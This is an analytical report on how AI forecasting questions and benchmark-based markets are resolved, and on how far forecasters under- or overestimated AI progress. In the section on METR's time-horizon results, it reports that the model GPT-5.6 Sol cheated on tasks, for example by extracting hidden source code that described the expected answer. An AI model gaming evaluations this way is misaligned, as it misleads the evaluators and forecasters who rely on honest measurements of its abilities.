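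According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, the competition last took place in 2019, without judges. Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) had to resolve as ambiguous about a month after it opened. The question about weakly general AI avoided this because it requires a test of the same type, not the prize itself, but somebody now has to decide what such a test would look like. Metaculus's administrators have noted that judges in the old competition asked chatbots Winograd questions, which suggests that a casual chat wouldn't be enough.

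Some people think AI has nearly met the criteria. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) summarised a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. He said GPT-4.5 had met the criterion for a weak Turing test, GPT-3 the one for the Winograd test and GPT-4 the one for the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

That combines the achievements of three models, while the question requires a single system. A newer model can presumably do what the older ones did, but somebody would still have to test it. The Turing test is a more serious obstacle. A comment on Manifold's *AGI When* notes that people in one experiment picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* calls the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the system fail.

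Other forecasters point to different obstacles. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* bet "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. That market's resolution depended on agreement among "industry experts", and another trader refused to bet for that reason, calling such experts biased.

Metaculus forecasters have pushed their date back while AI was improving quickly:

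| Date of forecast | Median | Time until the median date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | About 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | About 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | About 25 months |

The median moved 16 months later, but almost 11 months also passed, so the expected wait grew by only about five months. Even that need not mean that forecasters became more pessimistic. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve by 9 January 2026, and a 75% chance by June 2030. By July 2026 the early dates had gone by. If we remove them from the August 2025 forecast and leave everything else alone, the median moves to roughly the middle of 2029. The actual median was earlier than that, so forecasters had apparently become slightly more optimistic about the time remaining. (This calculation interpolates between three points, and different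 people may have forecast on the two dates.)

The question's wording isn't needed to explain the later median, but it may well explain why the early dates passed without a resolution. The title requires a system that someone has "tested", and companies have little reason to spend money on a discontinued prize format or a 1984 video game. If a capable system existed in 2025 and nobody tested it, forecasters who correctly predicted AI's abilities would still have gotten the question wrong. We can't tell how many forecasters took this into account. The factors that users listed beside the question don't help much, since one of the most popular was apparently a joke about an AI becoming an art student in Vienna.

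Forecast dates seem to depend on how demanding the Turing test is. In October 2025, the median in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022) was May 2029, about a year and a half after the median for weakly general AI. If administrators required the Loebner-style test to be this demanding, the date for weakly general AI should be at least as late. But only 175 people had forecast on the Turing test, compared with about 1,700 on weakly general AI, so the gap may be partly due to different people answering the two questions.

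Metaculus's harder question about general AI can resolve even if tests are missing. Under the criteria reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system*, a system can qualify through a demonstration, a "confident credible statement by its developers", or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. This makes the question more likely to get an answer, but without a demonstration, that answer relies on trusting either a company with an interest in saying "yes" or the three voters.

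### Scott Alexander's image bet

Even simple criteria can lead to disputes if somebody has to judge the result by eye. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bet one of his readers that by June 2025 an AI would be able to draw complicated scenes from a description. They chose five prompts, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. The AI would get ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was "correct in every particular".

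Alexander claimed victory that September with pictures from Google's Imagen. The model would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. He argued that this didn't matter because the bet was about whether an AI could put the right objects in the right relationship to each other. Critics replied that robots weren't in the prompts and that some details were wrong anyway. A data-labelling company then had its staff judge the pictures, and they sided with the critics. Alexander withdrew his claim. In July 2025 he claimed victory again, using pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

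Accepting the early claim instead of the later one would have dated the milestone about three years earlier. Robots were a reasonable substitute if the aim was to learn about composition. But a bettor who has already seen the pictures is in a poor position to relax a condition, and the phrase "every particular" leaves little room to do so.

### An unconfirmed proof from an unreleased model

Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the system that wrote it, unlike an image or a benchmark score. The fact that OpenAI hadn't released the model behind its Navier–Stokes claim of September 2026 is therefore no reason to reject the proof, although it makes it harder to find out how much people helped.

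Whether a claimed result counts depends on the event specified in the question. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) lists a related question about an AI system that solves a Millennium Prize Problem while "operating independently" and has its proof published after peer review. An announcement alone meets neither condition. If an AI found a proof in 2026 and a journal published it in 2028, the natural reading would be that the AI met the criteria in 2028.

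A question that asks only when an AI solves such a problem would work differently. Metaculus says that date questions resolve to the date on which the criteria were met, even if administrators can confirm this only later. If mathematicians accept the proof in 2027, the answer could still be September 2026. For the same reason, if a question has a deadline at the end of 2026, an administrator shouldn't resolve it "no" just because the checking is unfinished. It would be better to wait and resolve "no" if somebody finds an error that nobody can repair.

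Someone could also ask whether a proof will win the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize. The institute normally requires publication and then waits at least two years to see whether mathematicians accept the result. On that schedule, a correct proof from September 2026 could not win before late 2028.

LEAP's question is broader than the one on Metaculus because substantial help from the model is enough. A result could count for LEAP even if people guided the model through much of the work, but it would not meet Metaculus's requirement of independence. Neither question should be resolved on OpenAI's word that the mathematics is right. The self-graded Olympiad result is not a good precedent, because Christiano had agreed in advance to accept a defensible claim and others could check the answers against known solutions.

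### Questions settled by opinion

For artificial general intelligence (AGI), organisers often rely on people's judgement instead of tests. LEAP asks whether more than 50% of its panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In its spring 2026 results, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must outperform that professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

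A system that excelled in every occupation except one would not meet this definition, nor would a system that its developer kept for internal use. A footnote in the same article gives a different definition, under which AI must outperform the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, so panelists who remember different versions might vote differently about the same system.

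The experts' median answers were an 80% chance that the majority would agree before 2100 and, if so, a date of 2050. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance that the date falls by 2050 gives about a 40% chance of AGI by then, though the forecast is easy to misquote as 50%. The chance reaches 50% around 2057 if we interpolate between the experts' median date and their 75th percentile, 2065. Both estimates are rough, because the median of each answer may come from a different person.

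A vote can produce an answer when no test exists, and voters can weigh evidence the question's author never thought of. But the panelists are also forecasters, so one who predicted a late date has a small incentive to vote "not yet". With several hundred voters, each has little influence, so the bigger concern is probably who will be voting. If FRI replaces members over the decades, a forecaster has to predict the views of people who haven't joined yet.

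The 2022 tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists relies on one person's opinion. It should be easy to resolve, but a "no" would be harder to interpret. Bostrom might believe that AGI doesn't exist, use a stricter definition than other people, or not have commented. The experts' higher forecast could mean that they expected faster progress or that they had a different idea of what Bostrom would be willing to say.

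The Olympiad bet also relied on named judges, but Christiano had published detailed rules for the cases he expected. Traders could get his answer on a borderline case before betting more play money. Without such rules, forecasters have to guess how the judge will decide.

FRI corrected its early LEAP results after critics pointed out that it had presented a predicted share of votes as a probability. The distinction also affects how to score those forecasts. Suppose that in 2030, 40% of the panel says "rapid progress" best describes what happened, and 60% chooses one of the slower descriptions. The experts' average prediction of 23% would be 17 percentage points too low as a forecast of the vote share. Scored as a 23% probability that rapid progress would win the vote, it would get a Brier score of 0.053, which looks excellent. LEAP's later AGI question avoids this confusion by asking for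 the probability of a majority. The answers are still forecasts of what the panel will say, and a system could meet the definition of AGI for some time before most panelists agreed that it had.

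## Resolving a question when the measurement changes

Questions about benchmark scores can become ambiguous, although they look easier to resolve than questions about AGI because anyone can look up a score. A score comes from one set of tasks, run by one organisation with one harness, and any of these can change while a question is open. The resolution criteria may then fit two different numbers, and someone has to choose between them.

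### The tasks change

OSWorld's maintainers revise it continuously. According to Epoch AI, an update in July 2025 changed most of its desktop tasks, and the maintainers later updated 10% of the instructions. Another 10% of the tasks use live web data, so the test can become harder or easier without anyone editing it.

AI Digest had asked respondents to forecast the best OSWorld score by the end of 2025, but most of the benchmark's tasks changed before the question resolved. The organisers could still defend using the updated version, because the question didn't specify a version and developers had little reason to run new models on the old tasks.

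A question about whether AI had overtaken people would have been harder to resolve. Binksmith and colleagues give a human score of 72.4%, from computer science students who completed 267 of the original 369 tasks. Correcting the best AI score from 66.3% to 72.6% put AI above the students by less than one task. If the criteria had set the threshold at 72.4%, a resolver could have defended "yes". If they had said only "human performance", the resolver would have been comparing people and AI on different tests, and annulling the question would have been more reasonable.

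For Cybench, the organisers avoided this problem by tying the question to the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 paper, even if the benchmark's maintainers later replaced some of them. The disadvantage is that developers may stop reporting results on the old version.

LiveCodeBench Pro changes its problems by design. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the best score, so it treated GPT-5.2's 33% on one quarter's problems as a minimum for its question, even if systems did worse on later sets. But the best result over several small sets tends to overstate a system's ability. A model that solves 25% of such problems in the long run has a 31% chance of solving at least five, or 33%, of a set of 15, and a 78% chance of doing so at least once over four such sets.

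Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4, the hardest group, now has 43 problems, down from 50. Removing problems can raise a system's score even if the system hasn't improved. For example, a system that had solved 39 of the original 50 would have scored 78%. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, it would now score 91%.

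The invented question discussed earlier asks whether any system will score 90% on FrontierMath before 2027. If Epoch AI's stored answer to a problem is wrong, a system that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. With enough of these errors, no system could reach 90% on the old version by solving the problems correctly. A resolver could therefore defend using the corrected test, since the question was presumably about solving the problems. The old version would be the better choice only if the criteria had named it, or if the corrected set was clearly easier.

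The creator of Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* chose a simpler rule, resolving its FrontierMath items to the top score on a named leaderboard. The creator listed the best scores in December 2025 but did not fix a version of the test, so a score on the corrected problems counts if it appears on the leaderboard. The same market uses Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, to decide whether an open-source model has taken first place in the text category. Traders know where to look for the result, but whoever runs a leaderboard can change the test or the ranking method before the market closes.

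### The test turns out to be faulty

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

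That is about 82 faulty problems out of the benchmark's 500, or 16.4%. If a system could pass these only by already knowing the expected solutions, the highest score possible without that knowledge would be 83.6%. AI Digest's question about 2025 resolved at 80.9%, close to that limit, while the median forecast of 88% was above it. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty problems explained the result, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. The audit makes that explanation more plausible. But models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, so they must have passed some of the faulty ones. They may have remembered the solutions, or the tests may have rejected only some correct answers.

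The organisers can still defend 80.9% as the answer, because they asked for the best score on the benchmark, not a measure of programming skill. The audit is a better reason to reinterpret the forecasting error than to change the answer. Respondents may have been right about how quickly AI would improve at programming and wrong only about how high scores on the benchmark could go.

A question is harder to resolve if it is still open when the problems come to light. Moving it to another benchmark would change what people were forecasting, and the replacement may have problems of its own. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, in 2026. Unless the criteria provide for a replacement, the resolver should normally keep the original test and exclude a score only if there is good evidence that the system had seen the answers.

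### Different testers and different harnesses

OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, but the highest score Epoch AI found for the model was about 18.7%. A question about whether AI had reached 20% would have resolved "yes" based on OpenAI's figure and "no" based on Epoch AI's.

If the criteria accept any published result, OpenAI's figure counts. If they don't specify a source, there is a good case for using Epoch AI's, because it maintains the benchmark and tests models from different companies. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which is another reason to prefer an independent test, though this access doesn't show that OpenAI misused them.

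The choice of starting score also affects how large the forecasters' error appears. People who forecast after the o3 announcement seemed to have overestimated the 2025 gain by about ten points. But if Epoch AI's figure is used for the starting score as well as the final one, the score rose by 22 points, about five fewer than they expected. Much of their apparent overestimate may therefore have come from the change of tester.

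Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. AI Digest excluded o3's best-of-five score on SWE-bench Verified because a working programmer wouldn't have the tests used to choose the best attempt. For RE-Bench, however, it accepted a starting score of 0.61 from the best of 128 attempts at each task, because the attempts together cost less than paying a person to do the work. Both decisions are defensible, but a forecaster who applied one benchmark's rule to the other would have expected the wrong kind of score.

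The largest gap between two harnesses appeared on 3 September 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long task.

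The foundation reported both scores, so a preference for official results doesn't determine which one to use. For a question about the best score by any AI system, the resolver can defend 99.9%, because the harness is part of the system. For a question about how much models have improved since an earlier result, 62.7% is the better answer, because the foundation treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison. Using 99.9% there would count a change in the harness as an improvement in the model.

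### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% time horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
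|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

The first estimate is still the easiest to defend, because METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. The rules for AI Digest's 2026 survey also support it. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* reproduces those rules, which say a system may not have an unfair advantage over the people who attempted the tasks. Finding the hidden answer is clearly such an advantage.

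A resolver could also exclude GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR publishes an estimate for a public model once it is confident in that estimate. For a question about the longest horizon of the year, excluding the model gives the same result as using 11.3 hours, because METR had already estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon to be at least 16 hours.

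The other two estimates would have a large effect on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, which pays out separately for each threshold that a model exceeds, up to 50 hours. At 71 hours, every answer would resolve "yes". At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would settle only the answers up to 10 hours, which Mythos Preview had already passed. The market's rules don't cover cheating or lower bounds. Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours" therefore leaves it slightly unclear whether the answer for more than 16 hours should resolve "yes", since exactly 16 would not be enough.

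Even without cheating, the horizon depends on a fitted curve. METR estimates the chance that a model completes a task which takes a person time t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In a note on these modelling choices, METR (2026) describes an odd result for Claude Opus 4.6. If the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. An occasional failure on an easy task makes the curve flatter, and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer. Doing better on easy tasks can therefore lower the estimate.

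METR also corrected a mistake in its method on 3 March 2026. A trader in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* had quoted 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and the figure after the correction was 11 hours and 59 minutes. The market was to use whatever METR reported as of 30 April, so the corrected figure applied. Both figures fell in the market's 8 to 16 hour range, so the correction did not change the answer.

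Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* has a boundary at 12 hours. If Opus 4.6 had remained the leading model, the correction would have put the answer in a lower range by a margin of one minute. METR (2026) had cautioned about small gaps like this one in an earlier note on the limits of time horizons, writing that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

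A resolver still has to apply a narrow threshold as written. Under the rules quoted in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, the answer is "yes" if METR estimates during 2026 that a model has a horizon of at least three hours at 80% reliability. Mythos Preview's estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes appears to be enough, even though it exceeds the threshold by only 3%, because the question depends on METR's estimate, not the true horizon.

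### Only part of the test is run

AI Digest asked for the best average score on "the original 7" RE-Bench tasks, but the result it used, 1.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five of them. METR's current collection of tasks also includes only five from RE-Bench, so a resolver who insisted on all seven might have found no recent result.

The two missing tasks could have changed the average considerably. If the model had scored 0 on both, its average over all seven would have been 0.81. If the missing tasks were the two with the highest maximum scores, as estimated by Epoch AI, and the model had reached both maximums, the average would have been 1.53. These extremes are unlikely, but they would fall three ranges apart on Manifold's question *What will be the best normalized score achieved*.

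That market's title refers to the original seven tasks, but its rules name AI Digest as the source, so it resolves using 1.13. AI Digest itself could reasonably have used the five-task average as the best available estimate, or annulled the question because nobody had measured the quantity being forecast. Using the estimate allows the forecasts to be scored, but its close match with the median of 1.1 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

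### The category disappears

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the risk framework behind four of AI Digest's questions. The new framework no longer tracked persuasion. It also replaced the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with a narrower one for biological and chemical capabilities. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the persuasion and weapons questions would both resolve as ambiguous. The organisers later resolved the weapons question "yes" instead, but left the persuasion question without an answer.

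The "yes" resolution is defensible because the old definition of "high" risk could still apply to a new model, and Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 met it. But the question was about what OpenAI would report under its original categories, so a stricter reader could have kept the earlier decision.

Persuasion is the reverse case. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* asked whether OpenAI would report a persuasion score of "high" or above by 31 December 2025. Read literally, the question resolves "no", because OpenAI made no such report. The argument for annulling it is that it was about how persuasive AI would become, and OpenAI had stopped measuring that. But annulling it would deny credit to people who gave a low probability partly because they thought OpenAI might change its framework. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance at 15%, compared with a median of 40% in the survey.

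These decisions determine whether the survey's respondents appear to have done better than chance on OpenAI's risk levels:

| Weapons | Persuasion | Average Brier score of the median forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Annulled | Annulled | 0.141 |
| Yes | Annulled | 0.258 |
| Yes | No | 0.233 |

The forecasts look good under the May 2025 decision, slightly worse than chance (0.25) under the final decision, and slightly better than chance if the persuasion question resolves "no".

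Companies can change, as categories can. While the survey's revenue question was open, xAI acquired the social network X, whose revenue had little to do with AI. The organisers said they would estimate xAI's AI revenue separately. This kept the question close to its original meaning but made the answer depend partly on their own estimate instead of a published figure.

### Measuring stops

METR warns that its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. None of its roughly 230 tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Questions about the longest horizon at the end of 2026 may therefore resolve to a value that METR published months earlier.

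For questions about the best published result, a resolver can justify keeping the old value, but this may still have a perverse effect on how forecasters compare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's question about the longest horizon at 80% reliability, which is still open, the public gave the lowest median forecast and the superforecasters the highest. The public will have been closest if METR publishes nothing above Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, but the superforecasters would be closest if METR measured a model at six hours.

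AI Digest's 2026 question is about the doubling time instead. The method takes every model that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record, fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons, and calculates the doubling time from the slope. A trader on Manifold calculated that if METR had published nothing after Opus 4.6, the answer would have been 3.7 months. That figure would have described progress only up to February.

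Mythos Preview creates a different difficulty because its result, "at least 16 hours", is a minimum and can't be plotted as a single point. Plotting it at exactly 16 hours may make progress look slower than it was, while leaving the model out discards evidence that the record rose. The criteria allow for a successor to METR's set of tasks and let the resolver include 2026 models that METR tests after the end of the year. Eli Lifland makes the final decision. According to the AI Futures Project, he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he also resolved the 2025 questions and chose how to score them.

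Some METR staff anticipated this problem. A comment on Manifold's August market reports an informal poll in which 12 of them made forecasts for the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the longest 50% horizon would exceed 16 hours, provided METR still reported something similar, but only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 41% chance that METR would report a horizon above 16 hours, so quoting the 68% alone leaves out much of the uncertainty.

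Manifold's August market lets its creator cancel it if METR's new results become hard to compare with the old ones. The creator of Manifold's *Will GPT-5.1 have a longer METR time horizon than Gemini 3?* instead announced that, until METR published a figure for GPT-5.1 Thinking, the market would use the time horizon of a related model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was 2 hours and 42 minutes. Announcing this while people could still trade was fairer than choosing a substitute at the end, but the market then compared a different model from the one in its title.

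### How the choice can reverse a ranking

Suppose a question asks for the best ARC-AGI-3 score at the end of 2026, and its criteria don't mention harnesses. Forecaster A spreads probability evenly from 40% to 80%, and forecaster B from 60% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra's results are still the best available when the question resolves. For a forecast spread evenly from a to b, the CRPS for an outcome y inside the range is

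CRPS = ((y − a)³ + (b − y)³) / (3(b − a)²)

If the outcome is above the range, the CRPS is its distance from the middle of the range minus a sixth of the width. In percentage points, with lower scores better, the results are:

| Resolution | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 62.7%, Standard harness | 3.5 | 10.8 |
| 99.9%, OpenAI's features | 33.2 | 13.2 |
| 81.3%, average of the two | 14.6 | 3.4 |

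A wins clearly with the Standard harness and B with the other one. Averaging the two results favours B, giving it an even better score for predicting a result that nobody measured. An organiser who can't choose between the two results would do better to publish the scores under both.

The two forecasts are equally wide, so the ranking changes at 70%, halfway between their centres. If the competing results had been 62.7% and 68%, A would have won either way. An organiser can check whether the choice of result affects the ranking before spending much time on a dispute.

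The choice also affects whether the forecasters seem to have expected too little progress. 62.7% is at the 57th percentile of A's forecast and the 7th percentile of B's, so A looks well centred and B looks too optimistic. 99.9% is above A's entire range and almost at the top of B's, so both look too pessimistic.

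## How far forecasters underestimated progress, and why

Forecasters clearly underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks, especially in mathematics. They probably underestimated benchmark progress in general too, although the evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests. The record doesn't support the broader claim that they underestimated AI's effects on the world. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, but overestimated public concern and how much AI would help experienced programmers.

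The table gives the direction and size of the errors, in percentage points unless noted otherwise. It includes the scenario *AI 2027*, which its authors compared with what happened, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It also includes forecasts about a trial of AI coding tools, from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025).

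| Exercise | Forecast too low | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI questions resolved by 2021 | | 17 of 41 developments expected, 11 happened |
| Open Philanthropy tournament, to 2023 | Benchmarks (direction only) | Computing power and publications (direction only) |
| Hypermind, June 2022 | MATH by 37.6, MMLU by 10.4, Something Something v2 by 2.3 | CIFAR-10 by 3.8 |
| Hypermind, June 2023 | MMLU by 13.9, MATH by 5.5 | |
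| Metaculus, June 2023 | MMLU by about 4 | MATH by about 4 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2024 | MATH, MMLU and QuALITY: superforecasters gave the results an average chance of 12%, AI experts 30% | |
| AI Digest survey, end of 2025 | Cybench by 20, OSWorld by 12.6, FrontierMath by 0.7, RE-Bench by 0.03 on its own scale; revenue by 47% | SWE-bench Verified by 7.1; public concern (3.2 times the outcome) |
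| LEAP experts | FrontierMath in 2030 by at least 19, LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 by at least 19 | |
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | Millennium Prize Problem by about 28 years, if the proof holds | |
| *AI 2027*, predictions for 2025 | OpenAI's revenue by about 10% | SWE-bench Verified by 10.5 |
| Trial of AI coding tools, 2025 | | Time saved: by 43 (the programmers), 57 (machine-learning experts) and 58 (economists) |

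### Many questions, few independent tests

Four exercises asked forecasters to predict the best score on a benchmark by a date that has now passed: Hypermind's contests for 2022 and 2023, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and AI Digest's survey for 2025. The median forecast was too low on 12 of the 14 such questions. This count excludes LEAP, whose benchmark questions for 2026 and 2030 are still open. If the questions were independent and each forecast was equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of 12 or more being too low would be about 0.6%.

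But the questions weren't independent. GPT-4 alone, for example, decided both of the 2023 results. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions provide as much information about the average error as this number of independent questions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, 14 questions are equivalent to about three independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3 in this case. Adding forecasters wouldn't help either, because they would all be forecasting the same results.

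The real correlation between forecast errors is hard to estimate. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate with scores on the survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect one general capability. The errors could still be uncorrelated, since forecasters may have expected the general rise. In that survey, the errors weren't all in the same direction, as the median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified.

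A cruder approach is to count each deadline as one test. At all four deadlines, most of the forecasts were too low, which would happen by chance about one time in 16. This suggests a general bias, and the Open Philanthropy tournament adds a little more evidence for it.

The size of the bias seems to depend on the forecaster. Hypermind's forecasts for 2022 were 11.6 points too low on average. Forecasts from AI Digest's respondents, who expected unusually fast progress, were 6.6 points too low on the four benchmarks scored in percentages. Cotra, who came third, overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark.

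### Revenue, public concern and computing power

Revenue is the best evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's effects. Many of AI Digest's respondents assumed that AI companies' revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold, according to Epoch AI. Even *AI 2027*, which expected very fast progress, forecast revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd. But these forecasts were all about the same few companies during the same boom, so they should count as roughly one finding. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high, but that question is still open.

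Forecasters expected the public to become much more concerned about AI than it did. *AI 2027* also made its largest error in predicting public attention, according to the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update. But the project thinks people pay much more attention to AI than they did a year earlier, and wonders whether it chose a poor measure. AI Digest's question had a similar weakness, because it counted only people who named technology as the country's most important problem. Someone who worried a lot about AI but even more about the cost of living wouldn't be counted. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she would rather know where AI ranks among all issues, but knew of no regular poll that measures this.

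The evidence on computing power is mixed. The Open Philanthropy tournament's forecasts were too high, but some of the measures had little to do with AI. *AI 2027*'s predictions about computing power were mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the size of the largest training run. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasts of the cost of the most expensive training run appear to have been far too low.

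Most forecasters seem to have been right about the wider economy, with the clear exception of revenue. Todd says that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there haven't been any. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predicted.

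### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR's 2025 trial is the clearest case of forecasters expecting too much from AI. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers described each task before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

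Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, machine-learning experts by 38%, and economists by 39%. Tasks with AI allowed therefore took almost twice as long as the economists expected.

The experts had a reason to take the question seriously. Becker and colleagues offered them this payment, with a minimum of zero:

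$50 × (1 − (true ratio − predicted ratio)²)

The ratio is the time without AI divided by the time with it. The true ratio was 0.84. An economist who forecast that AI would save 39% of the time, which means a ratio of 1.64, would have earned about $18. Anyone who predicted no difference would have earned almost $49.

This was still only one forecasting question, and using 246 tasks made the answer more precise without adding more tests of the forecasters. The setting was also hard for AI, because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the programmers already knew them well. Becker and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that AI is unhelpful in other settings, or that later models would slow down the same people. But the experts had detailed information about the setting, so it doesn't fully excuse their forecasts.

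METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tasks without AI. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

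An outside blogger's reanalysis fits METR's suspicion that the tasks programmers held back from the experiment mattered. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected to take much less time with AI. If programmers can partly tell where AI will help, those held-back tasks would probably have shown a larger speed-up.

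METR thinks AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, so the original forecasts may have been too early rather than entirely wrong. The interval for the returning programmers includes a 24% saving, but it also includes no saving.

Better data will be hard to get, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. After METR's first trial, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. The AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast at coding. The project thinks this is probably an overestimate, and derives a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times from METR's second trial. A question about AI's effect on programming could resolve very differently depending on which source its criteria name.

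### *AI 2027* ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated progress. In February 2026, its authors estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, based on how quickly each quantity grew in the scenario and in reality. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when they published the scenario in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion that June, but OpenAI didn't reach it until October, which took about three times as long.

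In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated scores on this benchmark, which makes it the best-supported exception to the pattern of benchmark forecasts being too low. Faulty problems in the benchmark may have held scores down.

The overall figure of 65% depends on how the AI Futures Project combined its predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the project averaged within each category first, which gave a pace between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The result for time horizons was also affected by a mistake in a published graph. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but at 104% of the pace the project's model had actually predicted.

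In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. It had also dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that events were catching up with its predictions.

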